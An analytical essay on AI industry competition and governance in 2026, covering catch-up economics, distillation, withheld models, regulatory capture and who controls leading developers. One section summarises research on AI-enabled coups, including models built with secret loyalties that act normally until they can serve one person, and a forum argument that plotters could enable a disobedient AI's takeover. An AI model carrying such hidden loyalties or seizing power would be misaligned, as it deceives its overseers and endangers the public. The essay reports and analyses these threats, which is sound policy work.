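### Do large budgets stop paying?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that followers will eventually draw level anyway, because large budgets buy less and less. They compare a leader with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on training every time, and they make these assumptions:

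- The leader's spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold a year.
- Chips do 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better methods make each operation go 2.8 times as far. Both developers get these gains in full.
- Both train on the same kind of text, and their prediction error follows a version of the scaling law, $L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$, where *C* is effective compute.

The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. Their difference in error after *t* years is

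$$\Delta L = A\left[(3.9)^t C_0\right]^{-0.155} - A\left[(14)^t C_0\right]^{-0.155}$$

where *A* is 1070 and *C*₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ operations. The gap widens at first, because the leader improves faster. Then the leader starts to run out of error to remove, while the meek developer still has plenty. With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty.

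That is slow, because a company that stayed ahead for ten years would have time to do almost anything with its lead. By the twentieth year, the leader in this model would be spending more than $100 trillion on a single training run, so spending has to stop growing well before then. Gundlach and colleagues tried versions of the model in which growth slows or stops after five years and found that the gap hardly changed.

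Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best models on an exam, but that is better evidence of what customers can afford to use than of what rivals can afford to train. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

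In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) examined the same falling costs and expected the leaders to stay ahead. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Almost anyone could then afford to train that classifier, but a company still spending $1,000 could train something far better. Heim and Huang also describe this performance effect, which means the leader may be the only one with each new ability until costs fall again.

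The leading models kept improving in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the top score on Epoch's index rose from about 159 in April to 166 in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That increase of about 7 points is nearly as large as the gap between open and closed models in the spring.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Pilz and colleagues accept that followers catch up wherever performance has a ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost nothing. Gundlach and colleagues built a ceiling into their model by measuring performance as prediction error, which can't fall below 1.7. The disagreement is therefore about whether the abilities people care about have ceilings.

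*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, accepts that the answer depends on the measure. It proves that the gap always disappears eventually on a score with a maximum. On a score without one, the gap disappears only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A score growing at that rate would rise by only about 0.7 if compute went from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations, and hardly anything useful grows that slowly.

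An ability can have a ceiling on one measure and none on another. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a test of single steps, they look almost identical. But if one wrong step ruins the job, the first model has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps, and the second has the same chance of finishing one of about 690. A customer who checks the work after every step will soon see no reason to pay for the better model, but one who wants to hand over a month's work will keep paying for it.

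This distinction seems more useful than either of the original predictions. It implies that American chip controls can only delay China on abilities with a ceiling, but could hold it back on abilities without one for as long as the controls last. The result depends on followers sharing in progress. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may keep their best methods secret, which would slow followers down, but the result holds as long as some progress is still shared.

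### When a short lead would be enough

A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI speeds up AI research. Pilz and colleagues mention in a footnote that a leader with better models could run more and better automated researchers, and so improve its chips and methods faster than anyone else.

Suppose a laboratory has a four-month lead and builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. By the time a follower has a similar model, the leader has done work that would have taken eight months at the old pace. The follower's research then speeds up too, so the lag is still four months, but the difference in ability is about twice as large as before. If each new model sped up research by more than the last, the difference would keep growing even though the lag stayed the same.

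That would put the leader out of reach only if it kept its discoveries secret and had enough compute for the extra researchers' experiments. Both conditions favour a company that already has a lot of chips. Some methods also work far better at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. A small developer could read about such a method and gain little from it.

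Public models can't yet fully replace human researchers. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its work, and none met its standard for employees. But a model can speed up research considerably without replacing anyone, so this result is only weak evidence that the leaders' advantage isn't already growing.

In some competitions, being slightly better is enough to win. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of trading, where the faster firm takes the profit, and lawsuits, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A government contract may go entirely to the best model even if the runner-up is nearly as good. A company can also use a brief lead to sign up customers who later find it inconvenient to leave, and so stay dominant after it loses its technical advantage.

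Other tasks require only a certain level of ability, so the leader's advantage ends once followers reach it. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a person who wants to cheat at chess gains nothing from a supercomputer. The same applies to some kinds of hacking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A stronger closed model helps Firefox users only if somebody has used it to find the flaws earlier or deliver the fixes faster.

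A six-month lead therefore seems unlikely to be decisive in most ordinary business. It could be decisive in a contest that the leader can finish within six months, or if AI research speeds up enough to fit several years' progress into six months.

### Distillation and the attempts to stop it

Distillation shortens the lead because the follower can learn from the leader's model as soon as it goes on sale. The follower often spreads its questions over many accounts, and it throws out the bad answers before training on the rest. Training on the leader's answers saves the follower much of the expensive trial and error of finding out what a good answer looks like. But the follower learns only from questions that it thinks to ask and that the leader's model will answer.

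Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weak hacking results support him. This makes some sense, because Anthropic's classifiers block many requests for help with attacks, so anyone copying Claude's answers would collect plenty of good code but few working exploits. But a company that had concentrated on programming would get the same pattern, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance.

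GLM-5.3 is ambiguous in a similar way. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes how Z.ai improved it through post-training, without replacing the underlying model. Answers from a stronger model are most useful in post-training, but a laboratory's own good ideas can also have a quick effect there.

Sellers can make copying harder by limiting bulk use, closing suspicious accounts, and showing only a summary of a model's reasoning. These measures inconvenience honest customers. A business that processes insurance claims may send millions of similar requests, as a copier would, and a scientist may need the full reasoning to check a result. One developer's defences do little if a competitor with fewer restrictions sells a model that is nearly as good. After Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, Moonshot reportedly turned to models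 from Google and Meta.

Open release weakens these defences further. Once one developer has distilled a closed model and published the weights, others can learn from the copy on their own machines, where the original seller can't monitor them. A crackdown would probably lengthen the lag, but mainly for the newest abilities, since models with the older ones have already been published and can't be withdrawn.

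The surest defence is not to sell the model at all.

### The models that laboratories keep back

Every lag given so far starts when a developer released or announced a closed model. The developer had the model before then, so its real lead is longer.

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and put it on sale in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than o3 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, nine months after o3 went on sale and thirteen months after the announcement. Anthropic let only trusted partners use Mythos Preview when it announced the model, and the public got Fable 5 about two months later.

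CAISI's July assessment offers a rare comparison between a withheld model and public ones. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Mythos Preview (withheld) | GPT-5.5 (public) | Opus 4.8 (public) | GLM-5.2 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known flaws | 57 | 41 | 38 | 21 |
| Hacking puzzles | 66 | 71 | 48 | 39 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 80 | 78 | 61 | 42 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 93 | 96 | 91 | 91 |

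Mythos was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict it. On the other three tests, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, was about as good or better. In most respects, then, Mythos was no more than a few weeks ahead of the best public model.

The gap in hacking ability between the models available to the public was narrower than these scores suggest, because CAISI tested the American models without the outer safeguards that block many of the same requests from ordinary customers. GLM-5.2 never refused during ten of the attack-building tasks. A criminal might therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one, so the leaders' advantage over criminals depends on their safeguards as well as on compute.

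Much less is known about models a company hasn't announced. Epoch AI's data include an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind described in May 2026 but hadn't released, and the entry has no score. Outsiders can't test such a system unless the company lets them, and a company may have models it has never mentioned. Mythos's lead of a few weeks in most areas is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead the best internal model is now.

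A laboratory may hold a model back because the model needs more safety testing, because there are too few chips to serve it to everyone, or because the company wants to use it for research before competitors can learn from its answers. But a company earns nothing directly from a model it doesn't sell, and Anthropic would struggle to keep up its spending on compute for long if it stopped selling its best models.

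## Does government approval strengthen the largest firms?

Government approval can strengthen the largest firms, but there is little sign that it has done so yet in the United States. As far as outsiders know, it has delayed only Anthropic and OpenAI, which are two of the largest developers. The price of compute is a much bigger obstacle to newcomers than any review so far. The risk would grow if the government required small developers to get approval too, or if it keeps deciding cases in private, where knowing the right officials can help a company.

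### Stigler's theory

The idea that regulation protects the companies it regulates owes a lot to the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", according to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but people now associate it with that idea.

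Stigler argued that an industry with political influence would seek regulation rather than money because a subsidy attracts new companies, which take a share of it, whereas a licensing requirement keeps them out. He noted that the US board that controlled airline routes had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Trucking companies were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for federal certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they carried grew enormously.

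This theory implies that the leading AI companies should want licensing, as Altman did in 2023, and should gradually bend it to suit themselves. But Stigler also noticed that politics can give small firms more weight than the market does. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest got 3.8%. ProMarket (2021) adds that industries oppose new regulation too often for the theory to explain where regulation comes from. The theory is probably better at predicting what might happen to an AI licensing agency after ten years than who will support creating one.

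### The cost of compliance

Some approval costs are the same for every company, so they weigh more heavily on small ones. If tests, lawyers and security work hypothetically cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 20% of a $100 million budget but 0.2% of a $10 billion one. It would also be about 14% of what MiniMax disclosed spending on research compute, 9% of Z.ai's figure, and 0.4% of OpenAI's in 2024.

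American medical device regulation provides some of the best evidence on how much such costs matter. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey, mostly of young companies, that put the average cost of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) moderate review at $24 million and of its strict review at $75 million. Rogers compared kinds of device that the FDA had moved to a more lightly regulated category with similar kinds it hadn't moved, before and after the change.

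When the FDA replaced strict review with moderate review, the number of first-time device makers entering the affected markets rose by 600%. Entry by existing device makers rose fivefold, so strict review had been holding them back too. When the FDA went from moderate review to almost none, first-time entry rose by 72% and entry by existing makers didn't change. Small, inexperienced companies accounted for the largest gains in innovation.

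Rogers used proper comparison groups, so this evidence is stronger than most, but it concerns established products such as soft contact lenses, whose risks the FDA already understood. Review may also be a new device company's largest expense, whereas renting chips for a 90-day frontier training run could cost $860 million even at early 2025 scale, and $20 million is about 2% of that. A fixed compliance cost would therefore do little to keep anyone away from the frontier, but it would do much more harm to developers well below it.

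Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows what can happen when a rule applies to firms of every size. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones arriving. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, so the loss included apps that people would have wanted. However, the GDPR applied even to one-person app developers, whom the serious proposals for frontier licences would exempt.

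Approval can also help large firms through their customers. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the websites had cut their suppliers by 15%, and they dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

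The websites may have been trying to limit their legal risk, and a bank choosing an AI model could reason the same way and prefer a developer that officials already seem comfortable with. It is less clear how long such an effect lasts. By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its starting level, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, and websites may have relaxed because regulators hardly enforced the law that year.

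To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic promised the government a significant amount of compute for testing and research. That burden has no close equivalent in these studies. If officials come to expect the same from every developer, those already short of chips will find it much harder to provide.

### Delay

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether to allow for the government's 30 days of access in their release schedules. The best closed models were roughly four to eight months ahead of the best open-weight ones in 2026, so 30 days is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Followers would gain a month on a leader that waited 30 days only if they didn't wait too. Chinese developers can publish their weights without asking the US government, so an American review would shorten the leaders'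 advantage over them.

The leading companies can be only a few weeks apart. If officials took two weeks to approve one company's model and a month to approve another's, they could decide which company was ahead. This gives officials a lot of power over how the incumbents rank, but it doesn't help newcomers.

A long review would hurt a start-up more than a large company, which can rely on income from its older models. The FDA's moderate review delays a device by ten months on average. An AI model delayed that long could be worse than free models by the time it went on sale.

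The order in which companies enter a market also matters, though studies of the FDA have produced conflicting results. Zucker (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, examined 1,080 drugs and found that the FDA approved the first treatments for a disease faster than later ones, probably because patients put less pressure on the agency once they have some treatment. A one-standard-deviation increase in a measure of how late a drug came was associated with a wait 3.6 months longer.

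According to the Smith School of Business, Ariel Stern found that the first medical device of a new kind spent about 34% longer in review than the next company's version, a difference of a little over seven months. Companies short of money were 25% to 52% less common among those that went first than among those that followed.

AI probably resembles devices more than drugs in this respect. No group of patients is waiting for one particular model, and officials must work out how to test each new ability. The leaders would then have to teach the regulator, and followers would benefit. But a small company with an original idea would have a strong reason to let someone else seek approval first.

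### Chosen partners and familiar faces

Early access for trusted partners mainly affects competition among the companies that use AI. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that, if early access becomes a real commercial advantage, the choice of partners may matter as much as the models. Officials who want to protect critical infrastructure will tend to choose the large companies that run it. Some of those companies, such as Google and Microsoft, also build AI, so they may get early access to a competitor's model.

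Taking part in the approval process could itself become an asset for developers. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a company can find out whether its model is covered only by engaging with the government, because the government's benchmark is classified. OpenAI could keep technical experts in Washington while officials examined GPT-5.6, but a start-up may not have anyone to send.

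Critics worry most about decisions that follow no written rule. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays Neil Chilson's argument that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that such decisions invite corruption and that companies can't plan around them. He would still support a formal approval process for the biggest models if it were hard to abuse.

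Established companies may do better even if everyone is honest. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including ones it never approved. Up to 70% of the large companies' advantage in speed arose because the FDA knew them from earlier applications and because they were often first to treat a disease. Familiarity alone explained 30% to 55% of the advantage. They also tested measures of political influence, such as lobbying budgets, and found no consistent effect.

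They reason that a regulator gradually learns how carefully a company works, so it has less to find out at the next review. A company the regulator knows well can benefit even if its safety record is slightly below average. By the time Mowshowitz wrote, CAISI had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, while any newcomer would be unfamiliar to it.

The finding about political influence applies less well to AI. The FDA has scientific reviewers and established procedures, whereas the White House's AI framework is secret and cabinet members have handled individual releases personally. CAISI knew Anthropic's models well, but that didn't protect the company in June, when it was on bad terms with the administration.

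### Lobbying and election money

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These were records for all three. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million, but these figures add up to $5.8 million. Nvidia counts its spending differently, so the comparison is approximate. Older technology companies have spent at this level for years. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

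Lobbying is a tiny expense for a leading developer. Anthropic's lobbying cost about 0.02% of what it spent on compute in the same quarter. A small developer would still struggle to match the result. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) lists rules on releasing new models among the main subjects of lobbying, along with data centres and whether developers may publish their models' weights. OpenAI also lobbied about antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could help the companies warn each other of attacks, but it could also make it easier for them to coordinate against smaller ones. The records give the subjects but not what each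 company asked for, so they don't show whether any company sought a rule to keep out rivals. The lobbying doesn't always work. AI companies tried and failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

Far more money went into the midterm elections, and the industry funded both sides. Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million, backed Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal regulation. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. After the vote, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million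 and Leading the Future at least $54 million.

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. By Sledge's count, they spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give the network another $25 million.

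When NDTV Profit reported the results, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates had won and two races were still uncalled, compared with 10 wins among Public First's 17 candidates. The win rates are weak evidence of influence, since many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. The donors also can't count on the winners to support their positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

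Executives at the leading developers disagree about the rules, which they presumably wouldn't if approval clearly protected their companies. Andreessen's position fits Stigler's theory, since a licence could shut out the start-ups he invests in, but Brockman's doesn't. Anthropic's is harder to interpret, because stricter rules might handicap its smaller rivals but would also bind Anthropic before almost anyone else. A company sincerely worried about AI would also support stricter rules.

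Money is also more effective at stopping a law than at passing one, because a bill must pass the House and get 60 votes in the Senate. The spending is therefore more likely to prolong the current informal system than to produce a formal licence. That could suit the large companies if Chilson is right about insiders.

### Exempting small developers

A regulator can avoid much of the harm to small developers by exempting them. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek R1 used about 4% of that compute, so a company like DeepSeek would have had no duties under the bill.

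The same compute limit would have missed some of the leaders' models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. They also question what counts as training compute, since a developer might leave out failed runs, or the compute it used to generate artificial training data, and so stay just under the limit. They would rather regulate companies whose total spending on AI research passes some threshold. Companies can dispute accounts too, but it is harder to hide a billion-dollar budget than to redesign one training run to stay under a compute limit.

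A badly placed threshold would still protect incumbents. In the invented example, if the rule began at $100 million, a developer that grew from $99 million to $101 million would owe $20 million. If it began at $1 billion, the cost would never exceed 2% of any developer's budget, but the rule would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. By contrast, the capability test in the June 2026 executive order covers any model with strong enough hacking skills, however little the developer spent.

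The Fable 5 case suggests that government approval does not simply shield the leading firms. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales while OpenAI and Google kept selling. But this didn't create an opening for a newcomer. Anthropic's large rivals were best placed to gain, and the losers included Legion, a small business that had built its product on Fable.

The large companies' opposition to stricter rules is similarly weak evidence. It suggests that they expect the costs to outweigh any protection, but a company can object to paying $20 million even if the same expense would put a smaller competitor out of business.

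### Open-weight developers

The developer of a closed model can promise a regulator that it will monitor and fix the model after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't make that promise.

The regulator therefore has one chance to get the decision right. Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that the FDA always has some reason to wait for more information, because a recall can't undo the damage to its reputation from approving a bad drug. That reason is stronger with open weights, so officials applying the same standard to open and closed models would probably take longer over the open ones and refuse them more often.

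Open-weight developers also have less revenue to cover the cost of a review, since other companies can sell access to their models. Some of these developers, such as Meta and Alibaba, are large. But open-weight models give customers a cheap alternative to the leading closed models, so a rule that discouraged open release would strengthen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google even if it didn't mention them.

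How much an approval rule would strengthen the largest firms would depend on whether it covered Chinese models. If the US government delayed only American open-weight models, customers could still download Chinese ones such as Kimi or GLM, and Chinese companies would gain most. To fully protect the leading closed-model companies, the government would have to stop Americans from using foreign models already on their computers. All recorded US interventions so far have concerned closed models, so there is no direct evidence of how officials would treat an open one.

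### Which designs favour incumbents?

Government approval would most clearly favour the largest firms if developers of every size had to go through the same process, especially if each had to pay for its own tests and supply the government with compute. Secret criteria would also help the largest firms, because developers could only learn what the government wants through personal contact with officials. Requiring developers to be able to withdraw their models would effectively ban open weights.

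An approval process would favour incumbents much less if it covered only companies above a high spending threshold and published everything about its tests except details that would help an attacker. If the government also paid for the testing, an efficient newcomer that crossed a capability threshold could go through review without giving up a fifth of its budget. The trade-off between caution and competition is hardest for open-weight models. Caution makes sense because their release is irreversible, but it also removes some of the strongest competition to the leading companies with closed models.

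## Is control by a few firms more dangerous than control by a government?

A government could do more damage with the most capable AI than a company could, because it already has an army, a police force and the power to make laws. But democracies have elections and courts to restrain their leaders, while the checks inside AI companies are mostly new and barely exist at Elon Musk's company. A close partnership between a government and a leading developer would probably be the most dangerous arrangement, since each is currently one of the main obstacles to the other's misuse of AI.

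### How AI could help someone take power

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs a lot of help. A president who cancels an election needs soldiers to guard the streets and officials to carry out orders, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. A coup by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could make such help unnecessary, and they describe three main ways a small group could use it to seize power.

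The group could use AI to replace the people whose cooperation it now needs. If AI systems could operate weapons, watch the population and run ministries, their obedience would matter more than the loyalty of soldiers and civil servants. This route best suits a head of state, who already commands the armed forces and could introduce such systems legally, one at a time, as modernisation. The resulting regime might last unusually long, because mutinies and general strikes work only while rulers need the people taking part. A company head doesn't command an army, but would have less to fear from a staff revolt if the company's AI did most of its work.

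Someone could also build an AI with a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally until it had a chance to serve one person's interests. The head of an AI company or a few senior engineers could do this most easily, because they control training. A head of state would need their help. If the army and the main ministries all bought the same model, each would be using a system secretly loyal to its maker. The loyalty could pass to later models too, because developers use existing models to build and test new ones.

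The remaining route is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking or designing weapons. Whoever controls the strongest unreleased model is well placed to use this route. At present that is the head of a company, but it would be a head of state if the government ran the only leading project. If rivals were only months behind, a group with this access would have little time to act, unless AI had begun to speed up AI research. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. That would require an enormous acceleration in AI progress, and competitors might catch up before the project's lead mattered.

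A president and a company head could also undermine each other. For example, a president who replaced soldiers with AI might discover too late that the company had made the AI loyal to its chief executive.

All three routes assume that the AI does what the plotters want. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to Davidson and colleagues, argues that people attempting such a coup would make it much easier for a disobedient AI to take power. They would have to trust the AI with the coup, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. No known AI system could yet run an army or a government department by itself, so this is all a forecast. The same reasoning suggests that the people in charge now matter, because they will decide what later systems may do and who can inspect them.

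### Who can overrule the head of an AI company?

Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX, where he is chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. Before SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, he controlled roughly 85% of its votes, largely through shares that carry ten votes each, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*.

Shareholders can't easily sue Musk either. Texas law lets SpaceX block lawsuits from investors who together hold less than 3% of its stock. At the $1.77 trillion valuation given in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), 3% was worth about $53 billion. At Tesla, by contrast, an investor with nine shares once persuaded a court to cancel Musk's pay package, although Musk won it back on appeal. He has too much control of SpaceX by the standard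 he set for Tesla, where he said he wanted enough control to keep the company on a good path, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, divides control between two groups. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another share that elects four of the seven directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the founders' share works:

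- It carries no right to profits, so the founders can give away nearly all their wealth without losing their votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.
- If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's.
- It disappears once fewer than three founders have been left in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date.

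Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares that normally carry no votes, so no single person can direct the company as Musk can direct SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* draws the same contrast. Ordinary investors can't force Anthropic to put profit first, but they can't force it to be careful either.

The trust is meant to do that, and its value depends on the trustees. They have no financial stake, but the founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, one of the scholars who defended the draft executive order in May, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Frazier also doesn't recall seeing an explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, exempts companies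 under this kind of control from having a fully independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to give a seat on that committee to its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister.

Commercial pressure comes from spending commitments as well as shareholders. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months for purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it could afford to delay a model for safety reasons, but taking its main products off the market for a year would be much harder.

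At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company but appoints all of its directors. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. On safety matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not investors' profits. The foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

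On paper, this is a clearer power to stop a release than the one at Anthropic, but most of the people who would use it also have duties to the company. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment by campaigners. The chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, is one of the two who don't. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Altman among the foundation's directors. The foundation also isn't the only one that can dismiss the company's directors, according to *November update* by Not For Private Gain, another group of campaigners.

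OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a safety concern, had prompted the firing, so the episode did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. Still, it shows that employees and investors, whom people often count as checks on a chief executive, can instead protect one from the board.

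Competition may be a stronger check than any of these voting rules. Customers can leave a company that abuses its position, and its rivals have the skills to notice a suspicious model and good reason to publicize it. A government can also fine a company, prosecute its executives or take its products off the market, while no comparable authority sits above a national government.

### When an owner changes the answers

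Musk has already shown that an owner can change a model's political answers. In 2025, a user asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

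Such a change doesn't require retraining. A company can edit the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the New York Times measured the effect over time by recreating older versions of Grok from xAI's past system prompts and asking them 41 political questions written by a research centre at the University of Chicago. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk could change a particular answer overnight but couldn't steer the model's politics very precisely.

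An earlier change was more obviously self-serving. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. If that is true, one employee could alter a chatbot's political answers without the company's approval. Either way, users caught the change quickly because it was crude. A secret loyalty of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe would be harder to catch because it would be built into the model's weights, which nobody can simply read.

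Later evidence is harder to interpret. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same abortion scripts on two releases of Grok and found that its answers had changed considerably, in a direction that matched Musk's public statements. The match doesn't prove that he ordered the change. The study also found that after a conversation about abortion, Grok's answers on gun control reflected the user's views on abortion. No other system tested did this.

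An owner's influence can spread beyond the chatbot. xAI's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that other AI systems had cited about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). Wikipedia neutrally reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The description is fair, but the choice to include it there slants the account. One sentence is not enough to tell whether that choice reflects Musk's politics or a broader conservative tilt.

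The best-documented political changes to an American model came from its owner, Elon Musk, while nobody has shown that Trump's order on "woke AI" changed any model's answers. But people who dislike Musk's changes can use another chatbot, whereas Beijing's rules apply to every public chatbot in mainland China.

### What restrains a government

Voters can remove a democratic government, judges can overrule it, and legislators and journalists can expose what it does. American officials faced most of these checks in 2026, when courts reviewed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, members of Congress questioned the Fable 5 shutdown, and reporters revealed officials' private objections to the wider release of Mythos. But none of this changed policy quickly.

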